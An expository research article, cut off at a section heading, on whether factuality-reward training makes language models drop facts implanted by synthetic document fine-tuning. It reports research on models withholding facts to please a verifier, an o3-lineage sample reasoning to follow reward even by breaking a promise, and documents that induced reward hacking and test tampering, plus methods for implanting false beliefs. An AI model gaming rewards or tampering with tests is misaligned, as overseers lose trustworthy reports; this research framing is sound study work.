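# Forgetting or conformity: why factuality training can erase facts taught by fine-tuning

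## The experiment and its ambiguous result

A large language model, the kind of program behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, learns most of its facts in pretraining, when it is trained to predict the next word in a very large body of text. Developers then train it further, in a stage called fine-tuning. Because models often state falsehoods fluently, part of this further training now aims to improve factuality. An automatic fact-checker, called the verifier, looks up the claims in a model's answer, and the model gets a higher reward when more of them pass.

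A verifier can only check claims against the sources it has. If fine-tuning has taught a model a fact that those sources don't contain, training against the verifier may teach the model not to state it. Researchers can test this by implanting a fact through fine-tuning, leaving it out of the verifier's sources, running the factuality training, and checking whether the model still states the fact. If the model stops, it may have learned to say what the verifier accepts, or it may have forgotten the fact. Fine-tuning can teach a fact so shallowly that almost any further training would remove it, regardless of how the verifier judged it.

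### From an answer to a reward

Factuality rewards grew out of tools that researchers built to measure factuality. *VERISCORE* (Song, Kim and Iyyer, 2024) describes a typical one. A language model extracts the checkable claims from an answer and skips advice, opinion and fiction. Each claim describes a single event or state in enough detail to stand alone. The tool searches Google for each claim and retrieves up to ten results, and a language model decides whether they support the claim. The answer's factual precision is the share of its claims that are supported.

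Chen, Kulikov and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Reason for Factuality*, turned this measure into a training signal, having first cut the check from about two minutes per answer to under five seconds. Their reward for a well-formed answer is

$$R = \frac{F}{T+1} + \lambda \log(1+F) + \mu\, b$$

where $T$ is the number of claims in the answer, $F$ is the number that the verifier supports, and $b$ is 1 if a language model prefers the answer to one from a reference model and 0 otherwise. The constants $\lambda$ and $\mu$ set the weights. The first term is precision, with the extra 1 to avoid dividing by zero. The other two terms are there because precision alone is easy to game: a model can score well by saying very little. In an early run, a model answered a question about a particular immigration lawyer with one line on the man and a long list of correct facts about immigration law.

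The score then has to change the model. Chen, Kulikov and colleagues use Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), a popular form of reinforcement learning, which is training by reward instead of by example. For each question the model produces a group of $N$ answers, and the verifier scores all of them. The advantage of answer $i$ is its reward minus the group's mean:

$$A_i = r_i - \frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N} r_j$$

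Training raises the probability of the words in answers with a positive advantage and lowers it for answers with a negative one. A cap on the size of each step keeps the changes small, usually along with a penalty for drifting from the starting model. *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills* (Chen, Asai and colleagues, 2025) uses another common version, which also divides the advantage by the standard deviation of the group's rewards.

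Only differences within the group matter, so a claim that appears in every sampled answer lowers all their scores equally and creates no pressure to drop it. *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (2026) notes that the same holds for whole subjects. When a verifier rejects every answer in a domain, the model gets no useful signal there and at worst stops improving. Training starts to push the model to drop a rejected fact once some sampled answers state it and others leave it out.

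### What happens to a claim that no source mentions

Annotators working with Song, Kim and Iyyer checked 320 claims against evidence and found that 176 were supported, only 9 were contradicted, and 135 (about 42%) were inconclusive. Because there were so few contradicted claims, Song and colleagues combined them with the inconclusive ones into a single "unsupported" category. This rule penalizes a claim that no source mentions exactly as much as one that the sources refute. The rule is still in use. *Only Say What You Know* (2026), for instance, uses the same score as its main measure.

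Chen, Asai and colleagues instead use a verifier that compares the whole answer with the retrieved documents and checks only for contradictions. An answer scores 1 if it has none and 0 if it has any, so claims that the documents don't address don't lower the score.

An example with an invented town and invented numbers shows how much this choice matters. Suppose a model has learned by fine-tuning that the town of Tarnholt moved its ferry terminal to the north shore in 2025. The verifier is uninformed, meaning that its sources cover Tarnholt but not the move. When asked about the town, the model sometimes gives nine well-documented claims plus the claim about the terminal move, and sometimes only the nine. The table gives the precision part of the reward for each answer under this verifier and under an informed verifier, which is the same system with the move added to its sources.

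| Verifier and scoring rule | Answer with the fact | Answer without it |
|---|---|---|
| Uninformed, unsupported counts as false | 9/11 ≈ 0.82 | 9/10 = 0.90 |
| Uninformed, only contradictions count | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Informed, unsupported counts as false | 10/11 ≈ 0.91 | 9/10 = 0.90 |

If nine answers in a group of ten mention the terminal and one omits it, the group's mean under the first row is about 0.826. The answer that omits it has an advantage of +0.074, and each of the others has about −0.008. If nothing else varies within the group, dividing by the standard deviation turns these into +3 and −0.33, as it would for a gap of any other size. Real answers differ in many other claims too, which weakens this effect. Under the second row, every advantage is zero. Chen, Asai and colleagues see the same property in their own variant, which rewards the share of claims without a contradiction.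 If the retrieved documents are all irrelevant, every answer gets the same reward.

The protection works only if the sources do not mention the terminal's location. If an old guidebook among them puts the terminal on the south shore, both rules penalize the model. The verifier also has to distinguish missing evidence from contradicting evidence, which language models do not do reliably. *LLMpedia* (2026), which checks machine-written encyclopedia entries, includes this distinction in its instructions as a hard rule with three worked examples, because a naive judge without it treats "the evidence does not mention this" as "the evidence refutes this". Experimenters would therefore do well to read the verifier's actual verdicts on the implanted fact rather than assume it followed the rule.

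### Implanting the fact

The model and the verifier draw mostly on the same public text, so on most questions a model that reports what it believes gives the same answer as one that reports what the verifier will accept. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) distinguishes truthfulness, saying what is true, from honesty, saying what one believes to be true, and points out that a training objective cannot depend directly on a model's beliefs. Developers can therefore reward only what they can check. To see which habit a model has learned, an experimenter needs a question on which the model's information differs from the verifier's. An invented fact, implanted in the model, provides one. The experimenter knows what the model learned and when, and can add the fact to the verifier's sources or remove it at will.

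The situation also arises when no one sets it up deliberately. *Knowledge-Level Consistency Reinforcement Learning* (2025) rewards claims that are likely to lie within the original model's reliable knowledge, and a fact taught by later fine-tuning would probably fall outside that knowledge. Chen, Asai and colleagues check each answer against at most ten web pages collected in advance for that question, so their verifier can miss information that is easy to find online.

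The usual way to implant a fact is synthetic document fine-tuning (SDF). In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) first expand the fact into a "universe context", several paragraphs describing a world in which it is true, including its background and consequences. For Tarnholt, that might cover the storm damage to the old pier, the council vote and the new bus route. A language model then proposes types of document, such as news reports, textbook passages and academic papers, and specific ideas within each type. Finally, it writes the documents and revises them. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) uses 11 key facts, 75 document types per fact and 40 ideas per type, which makes 33,000 ideas, and each idea yields between one and ten documents.

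Slocum and colleagues train on 40,000 such documents mixed with 40,000 ordinary web pages, using the same next-word prediction as in pretraining. Each synthetic document starts with a short marker. Without the marker and the web pages, the model tends to bring up the implanted fact in unrelated conversations. They train with LoRA, a technique that takes less computation because it adjusts only a small set of added weights (the numbers that determine a model's output) and leaves the original ones unchanged.

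An event from after the model's pretraining data ends suits this experiment well, because nothing the model has learned contradicts it and a verifier with older sources will have no information about it. The claim that gravity follows an inverse cube law, which Slocum and colleagues also implanted, is less suitable because it contradicts what the model learned in pretraining and any reference work the verifier might consult.

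The result also depends on how the fact is tested. Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, reports in *practical learnings from synthetic document finetuning* that its models often recalled an implanted fact when asked directly but failed to use it in a task where it was relevant. If recall were measured with direct questions before factuality training and with long essays afterwards, it would appear to drop even if the model had not changed.

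### From 90% to 40%

If the implant works, the model might mention the north shore in 90% of its answers to questions about the Tarnholt ferry before factuality training, and in 40% after training against the uninformed verifier.

On one reading, this is conformity. The model stops stating the fact because the verifier would reject it, but still holds the fact, meaning only that the information remains in the weights and can come out under the right conditions. Conformity in this sense doesn't require the model to reason about the verifier, though some models do reason about what training rewards. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026) reproduces a sample from the lineage of OpenAI's o3 model in which the model concludes that the rewarded behaviour is the stronger signal and that it should follow that signal even if that means breaking a promise.

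On the other reading, the fact erodes as a side effect of weight changes that training made for other reasons. Factuality training covers thousands of questions, and the updates that improve answers about medicine or film also change some of the weights that store the fact about the ferry terminal. How much damage to expect is an open question. According to *RL's Razor* (2025), reinforcement learning causes less forgetting than training on examples does, and forgetting increases as the model diverges from its starting point. But that work measured the loss of earlier abilities, not implanted facts, which may well be easier to erase.

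The drop is consistent with both forgetting and conformity because the experiment measures how often the model states the fact, and both would lower that rate. A model that remembers the fact as firmly as ever would state it 40% of the time if it withheld the fact in five of every nine answers where it would once have given it. So would a model whose memory of the terminal has faded until "north shore" is one guess among several. A mixture of the two would fit equally well, as would a general habit of shorter answers or a general readiness to say "I don't know". More samples would make the 40% estimate more precise but would not help distinguish these explanations.

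### Punished facts and held-out facts

Implanting many facts instead of one helps. For example, an experimenter could implant forty facts and randomly choose twenty to come up in the factuality training. These twenty are the punished facts. When the model states one, the verifier finds no support for it and the reward falls. The other twenty are the held-out facts, which the model learned in the same way but which no training question covers.

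The loss of punished facts is weak evidence by itself. It could come from conformity or erosion, but enough direct pressure against a statement might also destroy the underlying knowledge along with the habit of stating it. Direct pressure cannot explain a loss of the held-out facts, because the verifier never judged them. If the held-out facts stay at 90% while the punished ones drop to 40%, the model has learned a narrow lesson about particular questions, and general erosion looks unlikely. If the held-out facts fall as well, either the model has learned a general policy of conforming and applies it to them, or erosion has reached them.

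The best evidence on how far to expect a policy of conforming to spread comes from Yue and Vance (2026), in *Blind Spots Travel, Knowledge Stays Home*. They trained models of 7 to 8 billion parameters to answer short factual questions or say "I don't know". When they rejected correct answers to certain recognizable kinds of question, at least three quarters of the effect carried over to new questions of those kinds. When they instead rejected correct answers to a random half of the questions of every kind, only about 4% of the effect carried over to new questions. The models learned a rule only when something in the question indicated whether a correct answer would be rejected.

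If all forty implants concern events of 2025 in small harbour towns, a model can easily learn to avoid the category, so a drop in the held-out facts does little to distinguish erosion from conformity. If the implants have nothing visible in common, conformity is less likely to spread to the held-out facts, and erosion becomes the more likely explanation. However, the model might still recognise implants as a class by some internal trace. Slocum and colleagues found such traces for implants that contradict basic world knowledge, while more plausible ones looked much like genuine knowledge inside the model.

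### The nearest published experiments

As of December 2026, there are related studies, but none published appears to have run the whole design, with implanted facts, a verifier that lacks them, factuality training, and controls that separate conformity from erosion.

Some studies implant beliefs but don't use a factuality reward. In *Training on Documents About Reward Hacking Induces Reward Hacking*, Hu, Wright and colleagues used SDF to teach models either that Anthropic's Claude exploits flaws in its reward or that it does not. The documents clearly changed behaviour when the only later training rewarded correct formatting, but had a much weaker effect after realistic later training. This is consistent with erosion of the implanted beliefs, but Hu and colleagues measured only behaviour and did not test whether the models could still state what the documents had taught them. *Shallow Beliefs*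 (2026) implanted the idea that exploiting rewards is compatible with good conduct, and found that this did not protect a model from the wider misbehaviour that learning to exploit rewards can cause.

The closest experiment with a real factuality reward is Yue and Vance's, though it tested facts learned in pretraining, not fine-tuning. Their reward was 1 for an answer the judge accepted, 0 for a rejected one and 0.5 for "I don't know". In one set of runs, a strict judge rejected eleven of the twelve correct answers that a Llama model gave about capitals of former states, such as the Ottoman Empire. After 120 training steps, the model refused to answer 98% of unseen questions about former-state capitals it had known. When Yue and Vance blocked the words "I don't know", it gave the right capital for 94% of the questions it had refused. The model was withholding those facts, which is a very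 clear case of conformity.

This result doesn't settle what would happen to a fact taught by fine-tuning. The model had seen these capitals many times in pretraining, and the judge had learned them too. It put the probability that Rome was the capital of the Roman Republic at 0.96 and rejected the answer because the cut-off was 0.98. The same study also includes real losses. Four runs used a different model and a different set of questions, with an answer key that wrongly rejected more than a third of correct answers. By the end, those models answered "I don't know" to every question. When forced to answer, they were right 4% of the time, compared with 26% before training.

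## Why fine-tuned facts are easier to lose, and what makes them last

The capitals that Yue and Vance's model withheld came from pretraining, whereas a fact implanted by fine-tuning is much more recent. Right after fine-tuning, a model may say that the Tarnholt ferry terminal is on the north shore as reliably as it says that the Eiffel Tower is in Paris, and still be much closer to losing the fact about the terminal.

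### Small margins behind perfect accuracy

A language model gives every possible answer a probability. If it always replies with the likeliest one, a narrow lead and an enormous lead earn the same score on a test. The margin is the size of that lead in log-probability:

$$m = \log p(\text{preferred answer}) - \log p(\text{next answer})$$

The preferred answer is about 7 times as likely as its nearest rival at a margin of 2, and about 400 times as likely at a margin of 6.

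Suppose that further training on other subjects shifts each margin up or down at random, following a normal distribution with mean zero and standard deviation $\sigma$. The model changes its answer if the margin falls by more than $m$, which has probability

$$P(\text{answer changes}) = \Phi\left(-\frac{m}{\sigma}\right)$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. The table gives this probability for some invented margins and disturbances.

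| Margin before further training | $\sigma = 1.5$ | $\sigma = 3$ |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 9% | 25% |
| 4 | 0.4% | 9% |
| 6 | 0.003% | 2% |

If an experimenter implanted forty facts with a margin of 2, the milder disturbance would overturn three or four of them. Forty pretraining facts with a margin of 6 would almost certainly all survive. Both sets would score 100% before the further training, so no one could predict this difference from the earlier test scores.

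Fine-tuning often leaves modest margins because each training step raises the correct word's score in proportion to the gap between that word's probability and 1. The increases shrink as the model nears certainty, and fine-tuning usually ends around then. They shrink in pretraining too, but pretraining keeps returning to a common fact, often after training on other pages has reduced the margin.

### What later fine-tuning did to edited facts

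The calculation assumes that further training disturbs every fact equally, but experiments on edited models suggest that it disturbs recently added facts much more. Wen and Zhang (2025), in *On the Retention of Edited Knowledge in Fine-Tuned Language Models*, replaced true facts with false ones in GPT-2 XL, an older model with 48 layers. The facts came from COUNTERFACT, a collection of simple statements that each have a false alternative. For example, "Windows Mobile 6.5 was developed by Microsoft" has the alternative "Apple". The researchers edited 50 facts that the model had clearly known and left 100 others, which they call intrinsic facts, unedited for comparison.

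Wen and Zhang used four editing methods. Plain fine-tuning trained a single layer on the new statement for at most 25 steps. ROME calculates a small change to one layer, chosen because earlier research had located factual associations there. MEMIT, a related method, wrote ten facts at a time across six layers. MALMEN uses a second network trained to produce the weight changes. They ran the edits until they succeeded, so the edited facts began with a 100% success rate.

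Each edited model then went through one of four kinds of further fine-tuning:

- 60,000 passages of web text
- 3,000 true COUNTERFACT statements that the original model had got wrong
- 25,000 film reviews to classify as positive or negative
- 10,000 instructions with good answers

Wen and Zhang removed any training text that shared a significant word with the edited statements or their true answers, so the new data could not directly contradict the edits. They also stopped each kind of training at a fixed level of performance, so that every model was trained to a similar extent.

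The model retained about 80% of the intrinsic facts after the edits, and that share barely changed after each kind of fine-tuning. An unedited model kept a similar share after the same fine-tuning, so it is unclear how much of the missing 20% the edits caused. The model retained the edited facts less well, by an amount that depended on the editing method. ROME and MEMIT edits had the lowest retention rates after fine-tuning on web text, film reviews and instructions. MALMEN edits lasted about as well as intrinsic facts after those three, but less well after training on COUNTERFACT statements, where ROME edits lasted best.

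A check on Llama 3, a newer model with 8 billion parameters, gave a similar picture. These are the retention rates after fine-tuning on 100,000 instruction examples:

| Editing method | Edited facts | Intrinsic facts |
|---|---|---|
| ROME | 37% | 82% |
| Plain fine-tuning | 63% | 83% |
| MALMEN | 82% | 82% |

The tie makes MALMEN look slightly better than it is, because its edits fell from 100% to 82% during the instruction training, whereas the intrinsic facts had already dropped to about that level during editing.

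Small margins can't explain these losses. Just after a ROME edit, GPT-2 XL gave the false answer a probability above 99% on average, compared with about 60% for the right answer to an intrinsic question. If further training had disturbed both equally, the edits should have lasted longer. In the Windows Mobile example, Apple started with a probability of 0.992 and the next answer with 0.004, a log-probability margin of 5.5. Less than halfway through the first pass over the web text, Apple was at 0.297 and Intel at 0.179, a margin of 0.5, and Intel soon overtook it. A random shift with a standard deviation of 1.5 would cause a drop that large about once in 2,400 tries. Experimenters therefore need to measure margins during the factuality training as well as before it, to see how fast they shrink.

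When an edit failed, the model rarely went back to the original truth. It usually gave another answer of the same kind, as it did with Intel, while Microsoft remained much less likely. Cheng, Youssef and colleagues (2026), in *Can Fine-Tuning Erase Edits?*, likewise found that a model that had lost the edited answer "Philadelphia" said "London" instead of the original "Paris". They also found that surviving edits tended to have common words as answers, such as "English" or "piano". A model that has lost an edit often falls back on a common word, so it could still give such an answer after the edit is gone. Implanted facts with unusual answers are therefore a more reliable measure of retention. A few edits that initially failed began to work after fine-tuning. Cheng and colleagues think that other edits in the same batch had been suppressing them, and that fine-tuning erased those conflicting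 edits.

Cheng and colleagues ran a much larger comparison than Wen and Zhang's, with 254 combinations of model, editing method, number of edits and later fine-tuning. On zsRE, a question-answering test, the edited models lost on average 38% of their editing success when the later fine-tuning adjusted all the weights, and 29% when it used LoRA. When all the weights were adjusted, the loss was under 5% for GPT-J but about 74% for Llama 2. Edits made in large batches were often easier to lose. On GPT-2 XL, MEMIT lost 27% of its success after LoRA fine-tuning with 100 edits, and 67% with 10,000. If the same holds for other ways of implanting facts, putting forty in one model may make each more fragile.

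Freezing layers is not a dependable way to protect an implanted fact, because the two studies' results differ. When Wen and Zhang let only the last eight of the 48 layers change, edited facts survived as well as facts from pretraining. When they fine-tuned a window of five layers, edited facts survived least well if the window was centred on the edited layer, while the window's position made little difference to pretraining facts. They infer that an edit is stored in one place and a pretraining fact is spread over many layers. But in one of Cheng and colleagues' tests on Llama 2, edit success was 96% before fine-tuning, 98% after fine-tuning all layers, and 72% after fine-tuning only the layers that held no edits. They suggest that confining training to fewer layers forces larger changes in each.

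Both studies edited weights to change single statements, and neither used SDF. The closest method to SDF is Wen and Zhang's plain fine-tuning, which trains for 25 steps on one sentence, whereas SDF uses 40,000 varied documents. The two studies' results show that a model can recall a fact perfectly and still lose it easily, but they don't give a rate of loss for SDF.

### Few routes, one format and no protection

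Wen and Zhang suspect that intrinsic facts last because the model learned them from many different expressions. The capital of France appears in encyclopedias, novels and travel guides, and each may leave a slightly different route from a question to the answer. If later training damages one route, others remain, whereas an edit based on a single sentence has no other routes.

O'Neill, Kirkby and colleagues (2026), in *Can a Language Model Continually Learn Facts in its Weights?*, obtained results that at first seem to support this. They taught a small open model, Qwen3-4B, twenty invented facts one after another, such as that a metal called Zorvathine melts when cooled below −10 °C. They taught each fact either by repeating one statement in two formats or with 24 varied examples, including rewordings, questions with answers, consequences and contrasts with common knowledge. After the twentieth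 fact, models taught by repetition correctly answered 1% of questions about the first nineteen, compared with 46% for models taught with varied examples.

However, the varied examples covered the later facts as well as the earlier ones. To separate the two effects, O'Neill and colleagues taught the model one original fact and then ten later facts, using either method at each stage, and repeated this for 24 original facts. The table shows how often the model still answered questions about the original fact correctly.

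| Method for the original fact | Later facts taught by repetition | Later facts taught with varied examples |
|---|---|---|
| Repetition | 9.0% | 47.8% |
| Varied examples | 7.8% | 44.2% |

The method used for the later facts made a difference of about 38 points, but the method used for the original fact made no clear difference. This counts against the idea of many routes, at least at the scale of 24 examples, and suggests that varied later training simply does less damage. This may be because it moves the weights less. Training for 24 steps on one repeated sentence changes the weights more than 24 steps on varied sentences, and O'Neill and colleagues did not control the size of the updates.

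Their measurements also show that a newer fact can become the more likely answer while the model still retains much of the older one. In 54 cases, a model taught by repetition failed every question about an earlier fact. In those cases, the log-probability of the original statement typically kept 69% of the increase it had gained from teaching, and over two thirds of the wrong answers contained material from a later fact.

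Format may also matter. ROME edits survived later training best when that training also used short COUNTERFACT statements, and Wen and Zhang think that ROME ties a fact to that style of sentence. SDF facts might have a similar weakness, because the model learns them from news reports and textbook passages, while factuality training changes how it answers questions. Slocum and colleagues' results make a severe version of this problem unlikely, since their models learned facts from documents and used them in conversations and coding tasks. The researchers implanted facts equally well with synthetic conversations, as long as they also trained on the user's turns. An experimenter could implant half the facts with documents and half with conversations, then test whether one half fades faster.

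Later training also does little to protect the fact. If no training question concerns Tarnholt, the model loses no reward when an update improves an answer about medicine but damages the ferry fact. The usual penalty for drifting from the starting model helps only a little, because it compares the two models only on answers that come up in training. A common pretraining fact is safer because it bears on many of those answers.

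AlphaEdit, an editing method designed to leave other knowledge alone, writes new facts into directions in the weights that existing knowledge barely uses. This may leave the new facts unprotected during later fine-tuning. In Llama 2 with 100 edits, LoRA fine-tuning cut AlphaEdit's success by 35 points, but cut the success of MEMIT, another editing method, by only 10. Cheng and colleagues suggest that fine-tuning can freely overwrite the directions AlphaEdit uses because changing them doesn't affect the outputs that the training loss measures.

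### Belief depth and durability

SDF might do better than editing, because it produces something closer to real belief. Slocum and colleagues measured "belief depth" in three ways, using Llama 3.3 70B and 24 false facts, such as that cakes bake best at 450 °F instead of 350 °F.

To test generality, the researchers gave the model tasks in which the fact mattered indirectly, such as writing code for a smart oven or estimating a bakery's maintenance budget. To test robustness, they told the model that its recent training had included something false and asked what it really believed, or had another model argue against the fact over four turns. They also checked whether the model's internal representation of the fact resembled its representations of true statements. SDF did well on all three tests for plausible facts and worse for blatant falsehoods. AlphaEdit did poorly throughout, and the model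 gave up beliefs created by a prompt when they were challenged.

None of these tests changes the model's weights. An argument only adds text for the model to respond to. Further training changes the weights that produce the belief, so a model could defend the claim about the 450 °F oven through four rounds of debate and still stop believing it after a few hours of training on film reviews. Sutradhar and Roger (2026) adopted the same three kinds of measure in *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?*, so high scores there would not show that beliefs survive further training either.

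There is some reason to expect facts learned more deeply to last longer. When Slocum and colleagues kept the number of documents at 40,000 but made them more diverse, scores on direct questions changed little, while scores on tests of indirect use improved greatly. A fact with more connections to other knowledge might be harder to lose. O'Neill and colleagues compared fifteen training set-ups and found that models that could recite a new fact but not use it tended to retain less after twenty facts (rank correlation −0.68). But each set-up used the same method for every fact, and their crossed test suggests that the later facts caused much of the difference in retention.

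*Early Data Exposure Improves Robustness to Subsequent Fine-Tuning* (Feng, Ghosal and colleagues, 2026) provides the clearest evidence that two models can test equally well straight after learning something and still differ in how well they retain it. The researchers pretrained models of 135 million parameters on about 10 billion tokens (words or parts of words) of web text, trained them on texts about music until they stopped improving, and then trained them on chemistry. Some of the models had already seen some of the music texts during pretraining. After the music training, all the models predicted music texts about equally well. After the chemistry training, the models with more early exposure had lost less of that ability. The study measured skill in a whole domain, not belief in single facts.

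### Implanted facts that lasted

Some facts taught by fine-tuning last. In *Learning and Unlearning of Fabricated Knowledge in Language Models*, Sun, Miller and colleagues (2024) wrote five false facts, each a paragraph long, that clashed with common knowledge. They added 200 rewordings of each to the fine-tuning data of PaLM-8B, an older Google model. After 10,000 further training steps without seeing the fact again, the model could still predict many of the surprising keywords. When it had seen a fact only ten times, it forgot quickly at first, then levelled off, still able to predict some of the keywords. It forgot mundane paragraphs with the same keywords much sooner, and it also forgot randomly jumbled paragraphs much sooner.

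The weight changes that stored a false fact were almost perpendicular to those from the later, ordinary fine-tuning (cosine similarity 0.003), so the later training may have left the fact intact. But each step used only two examples, and predicting a keyword in a familiar paragraph is much easier than answering a new question about it.

This makes it hard to choose which facts to teach. A minor recent event suits the ferry experiment, but Sun and colleagues' results suggest that the model may soon forget a fact that doesn't conflict with its existing knowledge. A startling fact may last longer, but Slocum and colleagues found that the most implausible implanted facts held up less well under scrutiny. If both patterns hold for SDF, the facts that last longest could be the ones that hold up worst under scrutiny.

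Hu and colleagues also found that documents claiming that Claude exploits its rewards still slightly increased such behaviour after every realistic kind of later training, although some of the differences may be noise. Almost all of the most harmful effects vanished. For instance, the rate at which models tampered with the tests that graded their code returned to zero or close to it.

The documents' influence could also stay hidden until later training. One group of models showed very little reward-seeking after supervised training, but when Hu and colleagues then rewarded exploiting flaws, the models trained on the documents became much more reward-seeking than the others. To get these effects, Hu and colleagues used 92 million tokens in one set of documents and 150 million in the other, compared with about 20 million for one of Slocum and colleagues' facts.

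The effects tended to last better through reinforcement learning than through supervised training. Hu and colleagues think this is because reinforcement learning trains on the model's own outputs. O'Neill and colleagues found a similar pattern when they taught facts by having the model imitate a copy of itself that could see the fact. After being taught twenty facts, the model correctly answered 13% of questions about earlier ones if it had trained on the copy's answers, and 27% or 31%, depending on the variant, if it had trained on its own. Factuality training with GRPO also uses the model's own answers, so it may weaken an implanted fact less than the fine-tuning in Wen and Zhang's experiments did.

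Memorised test answers can last too. Researchers trained a Llama model with 8 billion parameters on the test questions of MMLU, a large multiple-choice exam, and then trained it to write like a pirate. It forgot very little, and at a higher learning rate it still kept most of the answers. They caution that memorising answers may require only small weight changes, which later training could easily leave unchanged. Factuality training may well do more damage, because it changes how a model answers factual questions, which is much closer to the implanted fact than pirate talk is to exam questions.

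### What helps, and what it costs

Varying the documents is the easiest improvement to make. The 40,000 documents for one fact cost Slocum and colleagues about $80 with one commercial model and $16 with a cheaper one, so forty facts would cost between $640 and $3,200. Models usually learn a plausible fact from between 2,000 and 10,000 documents, so it could cost less. Varied documents are proven to help the model use the fact more flexibly, but O'Neill and colleagues' crossed test gives no reason to expect that the fact also lasts longer.

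Heavy implanting also has side effects. Sutradhar and Roger found that SDF on a single false fact damaged a model's ability to tell real things from invented ones, which is a problem for a study of factuality. In O'Neill and colleagues' main experiment, average accuracy on a small set of general tests fell from 81% to 62% after implanting twenty facts, even with varied examples.

Varying the later training may help more. A factuality run on a few narrow topics could damage implanted facts more than a run on thousands of different questions would. The broader run mainly requires more computation, plus verifier calls for each new question.

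Early exposure has better direct evidence. In the experiments by Feng and colleagues described above, the models with early exposure also saw more music text in total, which could have explained their advantage. The researchers therefore ran a version in which every model saw the same amount and only the timing differed. Moving some of the music text into pretraining made the models slightly worse at music at first, but better at it after the chemistry training. Models with 1 billion parameters showed a similar benefit.

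Their explanation comes from a mathematical analysis of a simple two-layer network. Without early exposure, the network learns the new material by altering features that it also uses for other tasks, and later training overwrites them. With early exposure, it develops separate features that the later task never activates, so later training doesn't change them. Sun and colleagues' almost perpendicular updates fit this account. AlphaEdit fits it badly, since its edits also avoid directions that other knowledge uses, yet fade quickly. The theory assumes that later inputs never activate the separate features, which may not be true of real fine-tuning data.

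Most experimenters can't use early exposure because they would have to pretrain a model themselves. It would also change what they are testing, since a fact introduced during pretraining is no longer taught purely by fine-tuning.

Midtraining adds a stage of training on synthetic documents between pretraining and the final fine-tuning. In *Shared SFT Lessons Across Alignment, Model Organisms, and Toy Models*, de la Fuente and Conmy (2026) compared two versions of Qwen3-32B that other researchers had trained to behave well based on a philosophy of impermanence. One had only been fine-tuned on example answers, while the other had first been midtrained on documents. They then trained both on the original model's own answers to ordinary questions, and measured how far each moved back towards the original model's rate of harmful behaviour in test scenarios. At its worst point, the version without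 midtraining had lost 88% of the improvement, and the midtrained version had lost 39%.

That was a single run of each, and it measured a behaviour rather than a fact. But midtraining documents closely resemble SDF documents, so the result gives some hope that SDF facts are harder to lose than facts taught by example answers alone. Midtraining requires an extra training stage and another set of documents. It also makes any later loss harder to attribute, because the model has learned the fact in two ways.

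Replay means mixing older or more general material into the training that teaches something new. Feng and colleagues added 1% general web text to the music training, and the models kept more of their music skill after the chemistry training, though the gain was weaker in the 1-billion-parameter models. De la Fuente and Conmy used ordinary questions with the model's own answers. Including these from the start preserved both the trained behaviour and most of the model's score on a hard science test. When they added the same kind of material only after the behaviour was in place, the score recovered but the behaviour weakened. Answers to the same questions from a different model did not restore the score.

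Slocum and colleagues' standard recipe already includes a kind of replay, since half of its training texts are ordinary web pages. Adding more replay while implanting the fact takes some computation and, if the model writes the answers, time to generate them. Replaying the Tarnholt documents during the factuality training would protect the fact even better, but it would ruin the experiment by teaching the model the fact again while the verifier was penalizing it.

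## Other ways a factuality reward can silence a fact

An implanted fact can survive further training and still disappear from the model's answers for reasons other than conformity. The model may have learned to say "I don't know" whenever it is unsure, or to give shorter answers with fewer details. It may also have become worse at using what it has stored. Each of these can happen even if the verifier never judges the fact.

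### Saying "I don't know"

Many factuality rewards give some credit for admitting ignorance. Suppose an accepted answer earns $r_a$, a rejected one earns $r_r$, and "I don't know" earns $r_u$. If the verifier accepts the model's answer with probability $p$, answering earns more on average than abstaining only when

$$p > \frac{r_u - r_r}{r_a - r_r}$$

Yue and Vance's rewards of 1, 0 and 0.5 set this threshold at 0.5. Chen, Asai and colleagues gave "I don't know" a reward of 1, the same as a correct answer. That sets the threshold at 1, so abstaining never earns less than answering. Only the penalty for drifting from the starting model, which rarely abstained, discourages the model from always abstaining.

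They trained Qwen3-8B, an open model with 8 billion parameters, and tested it on PopQA and GPQA. PopQA contains questions about both famous and obscure subjects, and GPQA is a set of hard multiple-choice science questions.

| Measure | PopQA before | PopQA after | GPQA before | GPQA after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers, as a share of all questions | 71.2% | 26.8% | 50.0% | 28.3% |
| Accuracy on the questions it chose to answer | 22.3% | 40.2% | 49.4% | 60.9% |
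| Accuracy when required to answer | 20.2% | 20.6% | 48.2% | 48.8% |

After training, the model abstained on 55.2% of PopQA questions and 27.5% of GPQA questions. The last row suggests it had forgotten almost nothing, since its best guesses were as good as before. But it withheld some correct answers when it was free to abstain. The figures imply that the share of all PopQA questions it got right in that setting fell from about 20% to 18%, a loss of roughly one correct answer in eight.

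An implanted fact could easily be among the withheld answers if the model has less confidence in it than in most other facts. That confidence may be high at first, but Wen and Zhang's edits quickly lost their high initial probability. Abstention can therefore turn a partial loss of confidence into complete silence. Suppose the threshold is 0.5 and unrelated updates lower the model's confidence in the north shore from 0.9 to 0.45. The north shore may still be its best guess by far, but the model now answers "I don't know" every time.

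A poor verifier can make a model abstain on the vast majority of questions, as happened when *TruthRL* (2025) replaced its language-model verifier with a simple rule-based one. The model's hallucination rate was only 3.6%, compared with 19.4% under the language-model verifier, but its overall truthfulness score was −3.6 instead of 37.2. It would very likely have abstained on questions about an implanted fact too.

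Some rewards act on the reasoning that comes before the answer. *KnowRL* (Ren, Qiao and colleagues, 2026) splits the model's reasoning into individual facts and checks each one against reference knowledge. The aim is to teach the model where its knowledge ends, so that it says "I don't know" instead of inventing something. On SimpleQA, a set of short but difficult factual questions, this cut the rate of incorrect answers by 20.3% for models that had learned to reason from another model's examples. Fewer incorrect answers can mean more correct ones, more refusals or both, so the models may also have refused questions they could have answered. Under a reward like this, mentioning the ferry terminal's move in the reasoning could lower the model's reward, even if the final answer left it out.

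The method in *Knowledge-Level Consistency Reinforcement Learning* favours familiar facts more directly. For each question, it samples several answers from the base model, extracts their claims, and keeps the ones that an external check supports. The reward then encourages claims that fit this verified set. An implanted fact enters the set only if the base model states it and the check supports it. If the base model predates the implant, adding the fact to the verifier's sources won't get it into the set. An experimenter who compared informed and uninformed verifiers under this reward could see the fact disappear with both and wrongly conclude that it had eroded.

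### Shorter answers with fewer details

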